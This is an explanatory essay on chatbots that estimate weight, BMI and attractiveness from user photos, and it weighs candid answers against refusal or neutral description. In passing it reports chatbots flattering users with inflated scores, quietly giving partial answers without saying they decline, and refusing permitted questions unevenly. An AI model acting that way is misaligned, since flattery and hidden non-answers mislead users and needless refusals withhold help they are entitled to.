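# Chatbots that judge people's bodies from uploaded photos

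## What people ask, and how a chatbot arrives at an answer

Most widely used chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, run on vision-language models, programs that take images and text as input and answer in text. People use them to identify plants and read receipts. Some also upload photos of themselves and ask how much they weigh, how good-looking they are, or whether they look fat. These are three different kinds of question, and a good reply to one can be a bad reply to another.

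Callers to the helpline of Beat, a British eating disorder charity, have described sending photos to ChatGPT and asking it to guess their weight, according to HuffPost's *How AI Became Diet Culture's Latest Weapon* (2025). Other users ask for their body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A man who is 1.78 m tall and weighs 79 kg has a BMI of 24.9. If a chatbot tells him 27, he can discover the error of about two units with a bathroom scale and a tape measure. Body-fat percentage, the share of body weight that is fat, is harder to check at home. Researchers commonly measure it with DXA, a low-dose X-ray scan. It still has a true value, so an estimate can be judged by how close it comes. A good reply would also include a margin of error.

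"Rate my looks out of 10" has no single right answer, because what people find attractive varies between individuals and cultures, as The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) points out. A score of 6 can at most match the average mark that some group of people would give the same photo, and that average depends on the group. A bare "6" doesn't show whose taste it predicts. The article also reports a concern from Dawn Branley-Bell, a psychologist at Northumbria University, that people hear "unattractive" from another person as an opinion, while a "4" from an AI can feel like the result of scientific analysis. The Russian columnist Кулецкая, in *«У меня недостаточно хищный взгляд»* ("My gaze isn't predatory enough"), tried several face-rating apps. One faulted her gaze and another her chin, and her scores averaged 7.7. Bathroom scales that disagree can be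 tested with a known weight, but there is no equivalent standard for testing face-rating apps.

People who ask "Do I look fat?" often already have a view of themselves ("I look huge in this") and want someone to confirm or deny it. "Fat" has no agreed threshold. A chatbot could treat the question as a request for a BMI estimate, but the person may be asking about a shirt, hoping for comfort, or checking whether a fear is true.

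That last possibility is why clinicians take an interest. Body dysmorphic disorder is a mental disorder in which people are preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others see as slight or do not see at all. They often ask repeatedly whether the flaw is there, and each answer reassures them only briefly before they ask again. In *What Are the Dangers Around AI and Body Image?*, Hastings (2025) interviewed Emily Hemendinger, who directs a programme for obsessive-compulsive disorder at the University of Colorado. She said that when such a person uploads a picture, ChatGPT either replies that they look fine or confirms their worst fear and lists things to fix. She regards both outcomes as bad, because the reassurance wears off and has to be repeated, and the confirmation can deepen depression and intrusive thoughts. If she is right, "no, you look fine" can be accurate and still be a poor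 reply. Her remarks concern people with body dysmorphic disorder or an eating disorder, though, and a frank answer may do no harm to someone choosing between two shirts.

People tend to combine these requests. A single prompt may ask for a score, a list of faults and a plan for improvement, and the chatbot answers all of them in the same tone. A weight estimate, which a scale could prove wrong, then reads much like an opinion about appearance.

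### From the photo to the reply

The app may first shrink the photo, which loses detail. An image encoder, the part of the model that handles pictures, then typically divides the photo into small patches and converts each one into a long list of numbers. Developers train encoders on very large collections of images paired with text, so the numbers retain whatever in a picture helps to predict words about it, such as an outline typical of photos captioned "slim" or "stocky". They contain information about height in centimetres or weight in kilograms only if something in the picture hints at it.

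A chatbot's answer depends on the photo rather than the person. In Lenta.ru's *Используем нейросеть как стилиста* ("Using a neural network as a stylist"), Sofya Yaroshevskaya, a specialist in these tools, said that current models handle the basic geometry of a face well, including its proportions and symmetry, but often get the skin's undertone wrong. A warm lamp, the phone's white balance, a light filter or the colour of the wall behind the person can all change the colours in the photo. ChatGPT may therefore assign a woman one seasonal colour type in daylight and a different one in a photo taken that evening. Yaroshevskaya was talking about skin, but bodies present a similar difficulty, because the height of the camera, the lens, the stance and a loose jumper all change the outline.

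Next, the language model takes in the numbers from the image, the user's message, any earlier conversation, and the operator's instructions, which the company running the app writes and the user normally does not see. It may also receive saved memory, which consists of notes the app keeps from past conversations. TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new virtual fitting room* describes how ChatGPT's shopping answers, for example, can draw on a user's colour preferences or budget. A remark about dieting from last month could in principle reach the model in the same way.

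The model processes all of this as one long sequence, and nothing in the sequence separates evidence from opinion. The words "I look huge" and the image patches that show the person's waist can both influence the output. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the way an earlier number or opinion pulls an estimate toward it. They first studied it in people, but a number can also anchor a model's estimate, as when a user types "I'm about 85 kg, what would you guess?"

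The model then writes the reply one fragment of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software selects one. After "your body fat is probably around", for example, "22" and "25" may both be likely continuations, given the photo and the words so far. A second attempt with the same photo may therefore produce a different figure. Some newer models write out working before the answer, which can improve the result, but the working is generated in the same way.

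Nothing in this process measures the body. A photograph with no object of known size in it shows the body's proportions but not its actual size. Two adults with identical proportions, one 1.65 m tall and the other 1.80 m, would look the same in photographs taken against a plain wall from suitable distances. But if the shorter one weighs 65 kg, the taller one weighs about 84 kg, because volume grows with the cube of height. Their BMIs are 23.9 and 26.0, and the picture alone can't show which weight is right. Real people's proportions vary with height, and a door frame in the background gives some idea of size. Some chatbots can also crop or enlarge parts of an image, which helps with detail but cannot supply a missing scale.

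The number may still be useful. A fairground weight-guesser has no scale either and may come fairly close, since build, face and clothing are all related to weight to some degree. Finding out how close chatbots come requires testing them against real measurements. Users should, however, discount the apparent precision. "23.7%" looks like an instrument reading, but a model can write the digit after the decimal point simply because body-fat figures in its training text often have one.

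Many replies would be plausible continuations, and which one the model tends to give depends largely on a later stage of training. People compare alternative answers to the same message, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what they rated highly. Rewarding warmth makes the replies warmer, and rewarding agreement can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to say what the user seems to want or believe at the expense of accuracy.

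Developers train refusals in a similar way. They write a policy, collect requests that violate it along with replies that decline or change the subject, and train the model to reply that way. They may also run separate filters on the photo or the draft reply. Training gives the model a tendency to refuse but no exact boundary, so it can treat two very similar requests differently.

The answer also depends heavily on the user's instructions. Happy Mag's *ChatGPT is rating faces* describes a popular prompt that turns a selfie into a "face report", and says that most people seem to score between 7.5 and 8.3, though it gives no count. The magazine also admires the tone of the reports, which it finds neither too nice nor brutal. But the prompt, which the magazine prints, asks for balanced criticism and tells the chatbot to avoid exaggerated scores and harsh judgments. With those instructions,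 one would expect roughly this narrow range of pleasant scores, whoever is in the photo. *Why Are Teens Asking AI to Rate Their Faces?* (Behounek, 2026) reports that other users upload a picture and ask the AI to "rate me really harshly".

### How the practice spread

In May 2025, the Washington Post reported that people were uploading photos of themselves to ChatGPT, asking for unsparing assessments and posting the results on social media (partially reposted in El.kz's *Am I hot or not?*; summarised on 27 May by Republic World, 2025). Many also wanted a plan to "glow up", or improve their looks. The suggestions ranged from hair dye to Botox, and some users said they had spent thousands of dollars on them. One woman the Post interviewed, a 32-year-old in Australia, had uploaded her photo and asked how she could look better. She valued what she saw as the chatbot's objectivity (Al-Sibai, *Women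 With Body Image Issues Are Asking ChatGPT Something Terrible*).

By August, people were sharing their prompts. Hypebae's *Why Are People Suddenly Asking ChatGPT for Beauty Advice?* describes TikTok videos that supplied the wording, so viewers only had to add a photo of themselves. Most of these prompts were about hair and makeup.

Clinicians and charities were meanwhile hearing about more troubling uses. Toni Pikoos, a psychologist in Melbourne, told Rolling Stone that AI was coming up in almost every session with her clients who have body dysmorphic disorder, and that many of them now asked it to evaluate their attractiveness. BDD Foundation's *How is AI impacting those with BDD?* summarises the interview. Hemendinger's warning followed in September 2025. Beat's account of its helpline calls appeared in a column that November. The columnist also described how she had gone from asking ChatGPT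 for advice after surgery to "full-blown body-checking", the repeated inspection of one's own body. These reports come from people who see the worst cases, so they cannot show how common such cases are among everyone who uploads a photo.

A new wave of appearance prompts came in 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and a new image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0. Lenta.ru's writers had tried similar prompts a year earlier and been disappointed, because the chatbots invented style categories and repeated the same garment up to four times in a single picture. The writers attributed the new popularity mainly to the image generator, which could now present an analysis as an attractive, believable page, and partly to replies that flattered users less. Better presentation is not evidence that the chatbots' estimates became more accurate.

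The Korea Times reported that by August 2026 some services were comparing users' scores in real time and declaring a winner, while viewers mocked the low scorers in a live chat. People also now routinely upload pictures of their bodies when they shop. ChatGPT has a "Try On" button that uses a photo of the user to show them in the clothes. TechRadar's reviewer uploaded a full-length picture and found the clothes convincing, but complained that the feature had altered the body in the picture.

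Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many people ask chatbots to judge their bodies, and the available figures measure only related activity. VICE's *You Can Use ChatGPT for Looksmaxxing, but You'll Regret It* cites a Business Insider count of over 700,000 conversations with LooksmaxxingGPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that rates looks. One person may have had several of these conversations, and some may not have included a photo. Кулецкая, citing Vogue, reports more than 10 million downloads each for LooksMax AI and Umax, which are purpose-built rating apps rather than general chatbots.

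The survey closest to this topic is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, which covered 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who used AI, 57% had turned to it for information or advice about their health or body, and the share was 75% among 16- and 17-year-olds. But those figures would also count a question about a sprained ankle, and the survey did not ask who had uploaded a photo for a rating.

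## The case for answering candidly

Some people who ask chatbots to judge their looks have explained why. Ania Rucinski, the Australian woman in the Washington Post's report of May 2025, said that other people "filter things through their biases" and that ChatGPT does not. Kayla Drew, also 32, asked about her skin, hair, clothes and makeup, and spent about $200 as a result. When she asked about whitening her teeth, the chatbot told her to make sure her dental hygiene was good. She was pleased, because nobody else would have told her that. Al-Sibai, who summarised the Post's report, doubts that this was much use as advice on whitening. She is probably right, but friends do keep such remarks to themselves.

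Another summary, Republic World's *AI Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), says that users found chatbots more impartial than friends or family and liked replies that mentioned their imperfections. The Deep View's *Hey AI, am I hot or...?*, a newsletter item from the same week, mentions a 31-year-old who "wasn't looking for nice" and another user who was told they were "mid" and could go from a five to a seven with makeup and fillers. The item does not say where its quotations come from. Mohamed (2025), in *(Bot*)ched*, quotes Nadia, a user in the Middle East who found ChatGPT easier than talking to someone and "far less awkward".

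### An adult's own body

The simplest argument for giving people the frank answer they want is that the body is theirs. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification of how they should behave, includes the principle that users are intelligent adults and that they, not the model, must live with the consequences of their decisions. Under this principle, withholding help on the assumption that someone cannot handle it is "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". If a request carries risks the person may have missed, the model should point them out and then respect the choice. On this view, a man of 45 who asks whether he has put on weight since last year's photo should get a direct answer, as he would from a tailor.

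"Usually mistaken" is a factual claim, and the principle offers no evidence for it. It may be true of most people who upload a photo but false of the people clinicians see, and a chatbot often cannot tell which kind of user is asking, or whether the user is an adult. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) treats vulnerability as situational rather than as a fixed trait. It lists three signs: distress from comparing oneself with others, a wish for confirmation, and a belief that acquiring something will solve the problem. A user who writes that everyone at the gym looks better, that fillers would fix it, and "I'm right, aren't I?" shows all three. The paper also warns that overriding people's requests erodes their trust and drives them to disengage or look for workarounds.

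A warning may be enough in many cases. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025), which concerns brain data rather than photos, borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of soft paternalism. Under this approach, the system checks that the person understands the risk and, if so, goes ahead. For a weight estimate, this might take one sentence about the margin of error. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define a person's long-term good, and names individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. Supporters of candour would give most of that standing to the person in the photo.

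Respect for autonomy does not always favour giving a verdict, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can disempower people, classes a reply as preserving autonomy when it leaves the decision with the user, for example by telling them "you know your situation best". That suits someone who is wondering whether to have fillers, but replying "what feels right to you?" to someone who wants to know their BMI would evade the question. The argument from autonomy therefore supports telling people facts and leaving decisions to them, and it supports giving scores only if scores are facts.

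### What people hear in a refusal

If someone asks a friend "do I look fat?" and the friend changes the subject, many people would take that as a yes. A chatbot's user may interpret a refusal the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this. A hypothetical example shows how that interpretation could be right. Suppose the model classifies half the people who ask as heavy, and declines to answer 60% of them but only 10% of the others. Six out of seven refusals then go to people classified as heavy, so a user who takes a refusal as a yes will usually be right about how the model classified them.

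If the model refused everyone at the same rate, a refusal would reveal nothing about anyone's body. The argument is therefore stronger against uneven refusals than against refusals in general. But users see only their own conversations and cannot know the rate, so an anxious person might take a refusal as confirmation of their fears even if refusals were uniform.

The reason a chatbot gives for refusing also matters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the refusals. A refusal that cites inability places responsibility on the model, one that cites policy places it on outside rules, and one that cites ethics places it on the person who asked. Most of the models cited ethics, and the researchers think this may make people feel ashamed in sensitive contexts. Models may well decline questions about bodies more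 gently than harmful requests, but someone who asks for a weight estimate and gets a remark about healthy attitudes to weight could still conclude that the question was improper.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each evaluated 18 replies to factual questions. Some replies were correct and some false, and four of the five groups also saw refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers and least satisfied with the refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never did, so they did not take refusals as a sign of caution. Explanations helped only when refusals were infrequent.

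This result should discourage developers who hope that refusals will make a chatbot look prudent. It is also awkward for supporters of candour, because if people would rather have a false answer than none, their satisfaction is a poor guide to which reply serves them.

Some replies fall between a refusal and an answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes what it calls partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but nothing specific, and never says that it is declining. For example, a chatbot asked "how much do I weigh?" might reply with a paragraph on how weight depends on height and build. Anyone who values candour should probably prefer an open refusal, because a user who gets a partial reply may not notice that the question went unanswered.

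### False praise and the objective machine

Users learn nothing about their appearance from a chatbot that tells everyone they look great. *SIGMA* calls this kind of reassurance superficial helpfulness, and says that honesty serves a thoughtful person better than agreeableness. OpenAI's rules for its models also include honesty principles.

There is some evidence that the praise is inflated. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 score 102 photographs of faces from 1 to 7. The 2,513 people who had already rated the faces gave them an average of 3.0, while the models' averages ran from 4.4 to 5.2. The study is a preprint without peer review, the models have since been superseded, and Qoves, the company that ran the study, sells beauty advice.

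The models ranked the faces in much the same order as people did. For three of them, the rank correlation with the average human rating was about 0.75, where 1 means an identical order. The typical human rater's correlation with the average of the other raters was only 0.59. This evidence gives Rucinski some support, because a chatbot may predict the general opinion of a face better than one person would.

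The number itself is harder to interpret. The scale ran from "much less attractive than average" to "much more attractive than average", so a 4 should mean average. Human raters scored the typical face one point below that, and GPT-5.3 scored it 0.4 above. It is hard to say which was wrong, since the scale does not specify whose average it means. The study shows that chatbots score more generously than people, but not that they are less accurate. Scores also varied between repeated runs on the same faces. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, Claude and GPT reached 0.79 and Grok only 0.32.

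The objectivity users see in chatbots seems to be mostly the absence of a relationship. Jessica DeFino, a beauty critic quoted in The Deep View, says that ChatGPT seems more objective than friends and family because it does not factor in kindness or humour. Having no friendship to protect is a real advantage, but ChatGPT learned what "attractive" means from its training data. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute thinks that data probably includes forums where people, largely men rating women, rank each other's looks. Vered Shwartz, a computer scientist interviewed by Pitcher (2025) in *What does AI know about a 'glow-up'?*, also points to descriptions from beauty advertisements.

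The resulting bias may not run in the direction critics expect. All four models in the Qoves study rated Black faces more favourably, relative to White faces, than the human raters did, though the set contained only 13 Black faces. A harsh reply is not necessarily objective. The newsletter writer Molly White described a looks-rating bot that called a man "subhuman" on a scale made by a forum and introduced further advice with "Let me be honest".

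Candour also has to be about the question the person asked, and the case for frank answers doesn't require a chatbot to volunteer advice about surgery. One creator invited drastic suggestions by telling ChatGPT that she wanted to "glow up" for summer, "no matter how crazy", and its plan included baby botox and "filler tweaks". Pitcher, by contrast, asked how she could "glow up" and, after a brief exchange, was reading about surgery to remove fat from her cheeks.

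### Clothes, training and people without a scale

A chatbot can answer many practical questions without giving a score. It can tell someone choosing between two profile photos that one is blurred or badly lit, or tell someone choosing a jacket whether it pulls at the shoulders. These are visible facts, and blind people have an especially good reason to ask for them because they cannot check a mirror.

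People who are training often want to track changes in their bodies, which is harder. In *Digital Scale* (2025), a system built to estimate BMI from full-body photos was off by 7.9% on average, and by 13.4% on a dataset it was not trained on. For the 79 kg, 1.78 m man, those errors are roughly 6 kg and 11 kg. A few months of training may change his weight by less than that. The errors might partly cancel if he took every photo in the same way, but a new camera angle or a looser shirt could easily be mistaken for progress.

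Some people have no scale or refuse to step on one. *A Smartphone Application for Personal Assessments of Body Composition and Phenotyping* cites privacy and convenience as advantages of assessing one's body at home. Majmudar, Chandra and colleagues (2022), in *Smartphone camera based assessment of adiposity*, note that the usual ways of measuring body fat are often inaccurate, expensive or cumbersome. A rough figure from a photo could be better than none for someone who is just curious, but it would not be good enough for calculating a drug dose. For someone who avoids the scale because the number upsets them, an estimate helps only if the same number is less upsetting from a chatbot, and nobody seems to have studied that.

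### What candour requires

Weight, BMI and body fat are the easiest case because they have true values to report. *A method for measuring human body composition using digital images* compared an algorithm's estimates with DXA scans of 226 adults, and the average body-fat percentages were 32.8% and 32.9%. The algorithm also had each person's age, sex, race and measured BMI, and matching averages can hide large errors for individuals. Still, the researchers could check the estimates against a measurement. A candid chatbot would give a figure with an honest range, ask for the person's height if that would narrow the range, and mention that a scale would give their actual weight. If the photo shows only a face and the model has little evidence to work from, the candid answer is "I can't tell", which is a true statement about the evidence rather than a refusal.

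To give an attractiveness score candidly, a chatbot would have to say whose opinion it is predicting. It might say that a certain group of raters would probably give the photo about a 4 on average, and that individuals would disagree. Most people who ask for a score hope to learn much more than that. A score is also much harder to correct than a wrong weight estimate, and a man who is told he is a 4 may believe it for years. The case for answering is therefore much weaker here, even for someone who fully accepts the argument from autonomy.

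The candid reply to "Do I look fat?" depends on what the person means. If they are choosing between two shirts, the chatbot can say that one clings at the waist and the other hangs better. If they are asking about their health, it should estimate their BMI and give the margin of error. If they want to know what other people will think, it should predict that and make clear that it is a prediction. A flat "yes" or "no" may sound more candid, but the user would not know which question it answered.

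## The case for withholding the verdict

Even a careful answer to "do I look fat?" is a judgment of someone's body, and some people think a chatbot should not make one. Some of them want it to refuse to rate bodies or guess weights, and to address the worry behind the question instead. Others want it to describe what the photo shows and help with whatever the user is trying to do, without giving a score or verdict.

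### Refusing, and turning to the worry

Emily Hemendinger, the Colorado therapist who warned about reassurance from ChatGPT, told Hastings that she says to her patients and friends, "I'm not going to comment on your appearance", and then asks how they are feeling. If someone says something cruel about their own looks, she suggests replying that it sounds like a hard thought to have, which responds to the emotion without arguing about the flaw. She admits that this takes practice, and that most people's habit is to say "you look fine".

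Her advice was meant for people who know someone with body dysmorphic disorder or an eating disorder. Applying it to a chatbot that anyone can use requires further argument.

One argument is that numbers are easy to compare. Someone who gets a 6 can compare it with a friend's 7 or last month's 6.5, which is harder to do with a remark like "that jacket suits you". Weight guesses have the same problem. If a chatbot guesses 70 kg in March and 73 kg in April, the user may think they have gained weight when they were only wearing a thicker jumper. The same photo can also get a different number on a second attempt, which gives a disappointed user a reason to try again.

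Friends and relatives eventually stop giving reassurance. Hemendinger describes them losing patience and saying that they have already answered. Chatbots keep answering, and some users value them for it. In comments collected by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) on Be My AI, an app that describes photos for blind people, one user liked being able to ask questions "without it getting tired of answering". That helps someone sorting laundry. But if reassurance leads to more asking, as clinicians who treat body dysmorphic disorder believe, a chatbot that keeps answering removes a limit that other people would have set.

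Supporters of refusal also argue that a chatbot cannot tell a curious user from an ill one. Suppose that 5 of every 100 people who ask have body dysmorphic disorder or an eating disorder, and that the chatbot recognises 4 of those 5 from their messages but wrongly flags 10% of the other 95. It would flag 13 or 14 people, only 4 of them ill, and would still give a verdict to one ill person. These figures are invented, and the detection rate is probably generous, because a photo and a four-word question give the model very little information. Refusing only the flagged users would also reveal to them that the chatbot had flagged them as possibly ill.

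The alternative is to refuse everyone. In this example, 95 people would go without an answer to protect 5, which is worthwhile only if a verdict harms an ill person, on average, more than 19 times as much as it benefits anyone else. That could be true, since a relapse may matter far more than an idle question about one's looks. But most verdicts presumably don't cause a relapse. If only one in a hundred verdicts given to ill people did any harm, that harm would have to be more than 1,900 times the average benefit to everyone else.

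The last argument is that a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, interviewed 21 blind and low-vision people in the United States, one of whom had used AI to read a pregnancy test. The AI read the test as positive several times, which was stressful, and then as negative after more photos. If it had given no answer, this person would have had to find another way to read the test but would have avoided the false alarms. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, a chatbot should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

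This argument is weaker for weight than for looks, because a scale can correct a wrong judgment about weight. Withholding an answer also has a drawback, since the user can open a face-rating app instead. Hemendinger accepts that people may still go to ChatGPT after a friend declines to comment, but at least the friend isn't supplying the reassurance. A chatbot developer can make the same argument, though it doesn't help the user much if the next app is harsher.

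### Whether refusal shames or patronises

A user may take a refusal as a yes, or as a sign that the question was improper. Hemendinger announces her rule as a general one, which suggests a partial remedy. Before a user uploads a photo, a chatbot could likewise say that it doesn't judge anyone's body from photos. It would then have to keep to that rule with everyone. It could also give a reason that concerns the photo and not the user, for example that a picture without a known scale cannot show weight reliably.

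The charge of patronising people is harder to answer. A man who wants to know whether he has put on weight may not want a conversation about his feelings. The chatbot can keep its question short and let him ignore it. It can also work out his BMI from a height and weight he types in, since supporters of refusal object to judging photos, not to calculating BMI. But he still doesn't get what he asked for, because the answer might hurt somebody else. Supporters of refusal have to accept this, though they can argue that he loses little, because he can look in a mirror and judge for himself.

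A ban on all comments about appearance harms blind people much more than sighted people, who can see for themselves. Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, began developing Be My AI with OpenAI in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on its first widely available model that accepted images, the pilot began with nearly 200 testers and had grown to 16,000 by September. Testers repeatedly asked about the visible features of people they met and about their own, which a sighted person can learn by "looking in a mirror".

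For a time, blind people often could not get descriptions of faces. In September 2023, Be My Eyes told users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave them out of descriptions for privacy reasons. The organisation called this frustrating and said it made it hard for blind people "to check their own appearance". It wanted the model only to describe people, not to recognise them by name. OpenAI agreed that the benefits were large and said it was designing safeguards that would allow such descriptions.

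The same system card shows why a developer might want refusals. When testers prompted an early version of the model to advise a woman in a picture, it focused on body weight and body positivity. OpenAI treated this as an example of bias and of what it calls ungrounded inference, a conclusion that neither the image nor the user's text supports. It trained the model to refuse requests for such inferences about people, "a conservative approach" that it hoped to relax later in low-risk contexts.

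OpenAI was therefore trying to let the model describe people while stopping it from drawing conclusions about them. The description view relies on much the same distinction. Reporting someone's hair colour is clearly description and stating their job is clearly a conclusion, but body size is harder to classify, because a photo shows something of a person's build but not their weight.

### What blind people ask about their looks

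The most detailed record of this practice comes from Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. In late 2024 they gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that ran on GPT-4o and collected 551 diary entries over two-week periods. Only 2.3% of the goals were about understanding one's own appearance. Participants asked, for example, whether a face mask was on properly or whether their clothes matched. The researchers say these questions did not call for a subjective assessment.

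Most of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed did not use AI for their own appearance either. Some relied on touch, some called friends or family, and some checked for stains with Be My AI or Aira, a service that connects blind people to trained human agents. One woman remembered an Aira agent saving her from embarrassment when her bra was showing. She would consider AI for such checks if it guaranteed complete privacy, processed faces on the device and could simulate empathy. Another used to send photos of herself to her mother or a friend before posting them, in case underwear was hanging in the background, and now asks AI.

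Low use does not necessarily mean low interest. *BlindSpot*, a paper on an AI mirror for blind people, calls checking one's appearance "a pertinent need shared by many people". *More than One Step at a Time* (2025), a study of make-up routines, says existing tools rarely help people with vision impairments assess the final look. The participants in the diary study also knew researchers would read their entries, which may have discouraged them from asking about their bodies.

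When people do ask, many want facts. Several diary participants preferred neutral language, and one called it "manipulative" when the app added phrases such as "warm setting". She would rather have more information than less, but did not want an app telling her how to feel. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), an interview study with 14 Be My AI users, reports similar views. One woman objected to the label "an old woman" and suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead. Another said she would never use the app for anything that required human subjectivity, including fashion.

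This supports the description view, since people who depend on such tools ask for much the kind of reply it recommends. But they don't all want the chatbot to stop at plain facts. The woman who objected to "old" also used Be My AI to check the overall balance of her make-up, which is a matter of judgment. One diary participant wanted "best-effort estimates with caveats" where the app gave nothing. A woman in Sharma's study complained that over-cautious descriptions were less useful because they left out skin tone and gender. In an article from Microsoft, the researcher Stangl explains that blind people want different details of the same image depending on where it appears. On a dating site, these may include subjective or sensitive details of someone's appearance.

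### Description still selects, and it can hurt

A full-length photo contains far more facts than anyone would want to hear, so a chatbot has to choose which to mention. If it mentions the crease at someone's waist but not the colour of their shoes, the user may well hear a judgment in that choice. The user may also hear one if the chatbot describes the hair, the clothes and the room but never the body.

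The chatbot can't avoid the problem by listing everything, either. A University of Maryland study, reported in Mirchandani's *AI can describe a picture* (2026), found that Be My AI often gives blind users lengthy answers instead of the specific information they need. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend that an assistant find out the user's goal, restate it, and then give only what is relevant. This works well for someone who wants to know whether a shirt is smart enough for an interview, but less well for someone who asks "do I look fat?" That person may want to know about the size of their body, in which case the most relevant description comes close to a verdict.

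Accessibility guidance makes such judgments harder to avoid. *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) explains that the guidance asks for image descriptions that offer an experience comparable to seeing the image. A mirror shows a person's build, so a description that omits it falls short. "Medium build" might be acceptable as a description, but "a bit heavy" is an evaluation, and people will disagree about where to draw the line between description and evaluation.

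True descriptions can also hurt. Someone who already feels large may think all day about being told "The shirt pulls at the buttons," even though the remark is about the shirt. Supporters of description can reply that the user can change the shirt and, if sighted, has probably already noticed the problem. But a detailed description of their waist may give a person with body dysmorphic disorder more to check. Description is probably less risky than a score, but it does not offer the protection that refusal is meant to give.

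Descriptions can be wrong as well. In the diary study, 92% of the app's initial one-sentence descriptions contained no invented details, but 22% of its replies to answerable follow-up questions included something false. When one participant asked whether there was blue mould on some cheese, the app reported none, but a friend then found some. The model is now two years old, and most of the questions had nothing to do with bodies, so these rates are weak evidence of how well a current chatbot would describe a waistline. But they do show that a model can be good at summarising a picture and much worse at answering specific questions about it. A blind user, who can't check the answer against the photo, may have to find another person to ask.

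### One photo, three answers

Suppose a woman of 34 uploads a full-length photo and asks, "Do I look fat?" She doesn't mention that she is 1.68 m tall and weighs 68 kg, which gives a BMI of 24.1. She is wearing a close-fitting green shirt and straight jeans, and the camera was close to her at waist height. The replies below are invented.

| View | Reply |
|---|---|
| Candour | "I think most people would call your build average, though that's a prediction of their opinion. My rough guess at your BMI is 24, and it could easily be off by two or three. Your height and weight would give you the real figure." |
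| Refusal | "I don't judge anyone's body from a photo, because a picture isn't a reliable guide and a verdict rarely helps. Did something happen that made you wonder?" |
| Description | "I won't give a verdict on your body, but I can tell you about the photo. The shirt fits closely at the waist and the jeans hang straight, and the camera was near you at waist height, which makes your middle look larger than it would from across a room. If you're choosing an outfit, tell me what it's for." |

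If she is mildly curious, the candid reply answers her question, and she can check the BMI. The reply is pleasant only because her build is average, and a chatbot that follows the same rule would have to give some other users less welcome news. If she is anxious, she may try again with another photo. With an error of two or three units, the next BMI estimate could be 26, above the usual threshold for overweight, and she would then have two numbers to worry about.

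The refusal would be the same for anyone, so she can't infer anything about her body from it. It also gives her an opening to talk if something is wrong, perhaps a remark someone made at work. But if she only wanted an opinion on the shirt, the question about what happened will seem odd or intrusive. She also won't find out that the camera distorted her shape, which may be what worried her.

She does learn this from the description, and it may be the most useful fact in the three replies. The opening sentence also makes clear that the chatbot is withholding a verdict, but she could still take "fits closely at the waist" as a polite yes. If she is sighted, she can already see most of what the chatbot describes.

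A blind woman, however, might reasonably prefer the candid reply, or a description that included the words "medium build". The refusal gives her none of the information she could have got from a mirror, and the description covers the fit of her clothes but leaves out her build.

### The facts that would settle it

People who agree about all of this may still choose different replies because they weigh autonomy and protection differently. But much of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence could narrow it.

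- How accurate are the judgments? If chatbots usually came within a kilogram or two of the scale, it would be hard to refuse a weight guess on the ground that photos are unreliable. If they are often out by 10 kg, an honest margin of error leaves the candid reply with little to say.
- Do the answers follow the photo or the user's words? If writing "I look huge" raises the estimate, an anxious user gets her own fear back as though it were a finding. A description could shift in the same way, by dwelling on her waist.
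- What do the answers do to the people who ask? The case for refusing everyone depends on how much harm a verdict does to those who are ill, and on where people go after a refusal. The case for description depends on its being easier to live with than a score.
- Can a chatbot apply the rule it has? In the diary study, one participant met several refusals when she asked about gender or eye colour, while two others learned about their own appearance without difficulty. Refusal requires the chatbot to turn everyone down alike, and description requires the model to stop at "the shirt creases at the waist" every time, without adding that it looks too small for her.

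## What developers' rules allow and forbid

Any rules a company has about its chatbot judging people's bodies are usually spread over several documents. A usage policy tells customers what they may do with the product, a behaviour specification sets out how the model should respond, and a system card reports what the company tested before releasing the model. A man who uploads a colleague's photo and has the chatbot write insults about her weight may be breaking the usage policy. But if he uploads his own photo to ask about a jacket and the chatbot insults his body, he has broken no rule, and the fault lies in the model's behaviour.

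OpenAI publishes all of these documents, and most of the users described so far used its chatbot, ChatGPT. Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI write their own rules, which can't be inferred from OpenAI's.

### What customers may not do

The latest version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) takes effect on 20 November 2026. The previous version applies until then, according to OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies*.

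The clearest rule about bodies protects minors. Customers may not use OpenAI's services for "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing the body type or appearance of minors", or to promote unhealthy dieting or exercise to minors. The rule is at least a year old, since a printout of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from 3 October 2025 has the same wording. OpenAI kept that wording when it clarified its protections for children and teenagers in the new version.

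The line concerns the effect of a remark, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot may give a teenager a score. A 3 out of 10 could well shame someone, but a 9 probably wouldn't, so a customer whose app gave teenagers only high marks could argue that it stigmatised nobody. Similarly, a bare weight estimate isn't obviously stigmatising, although a teenager may take it that way.

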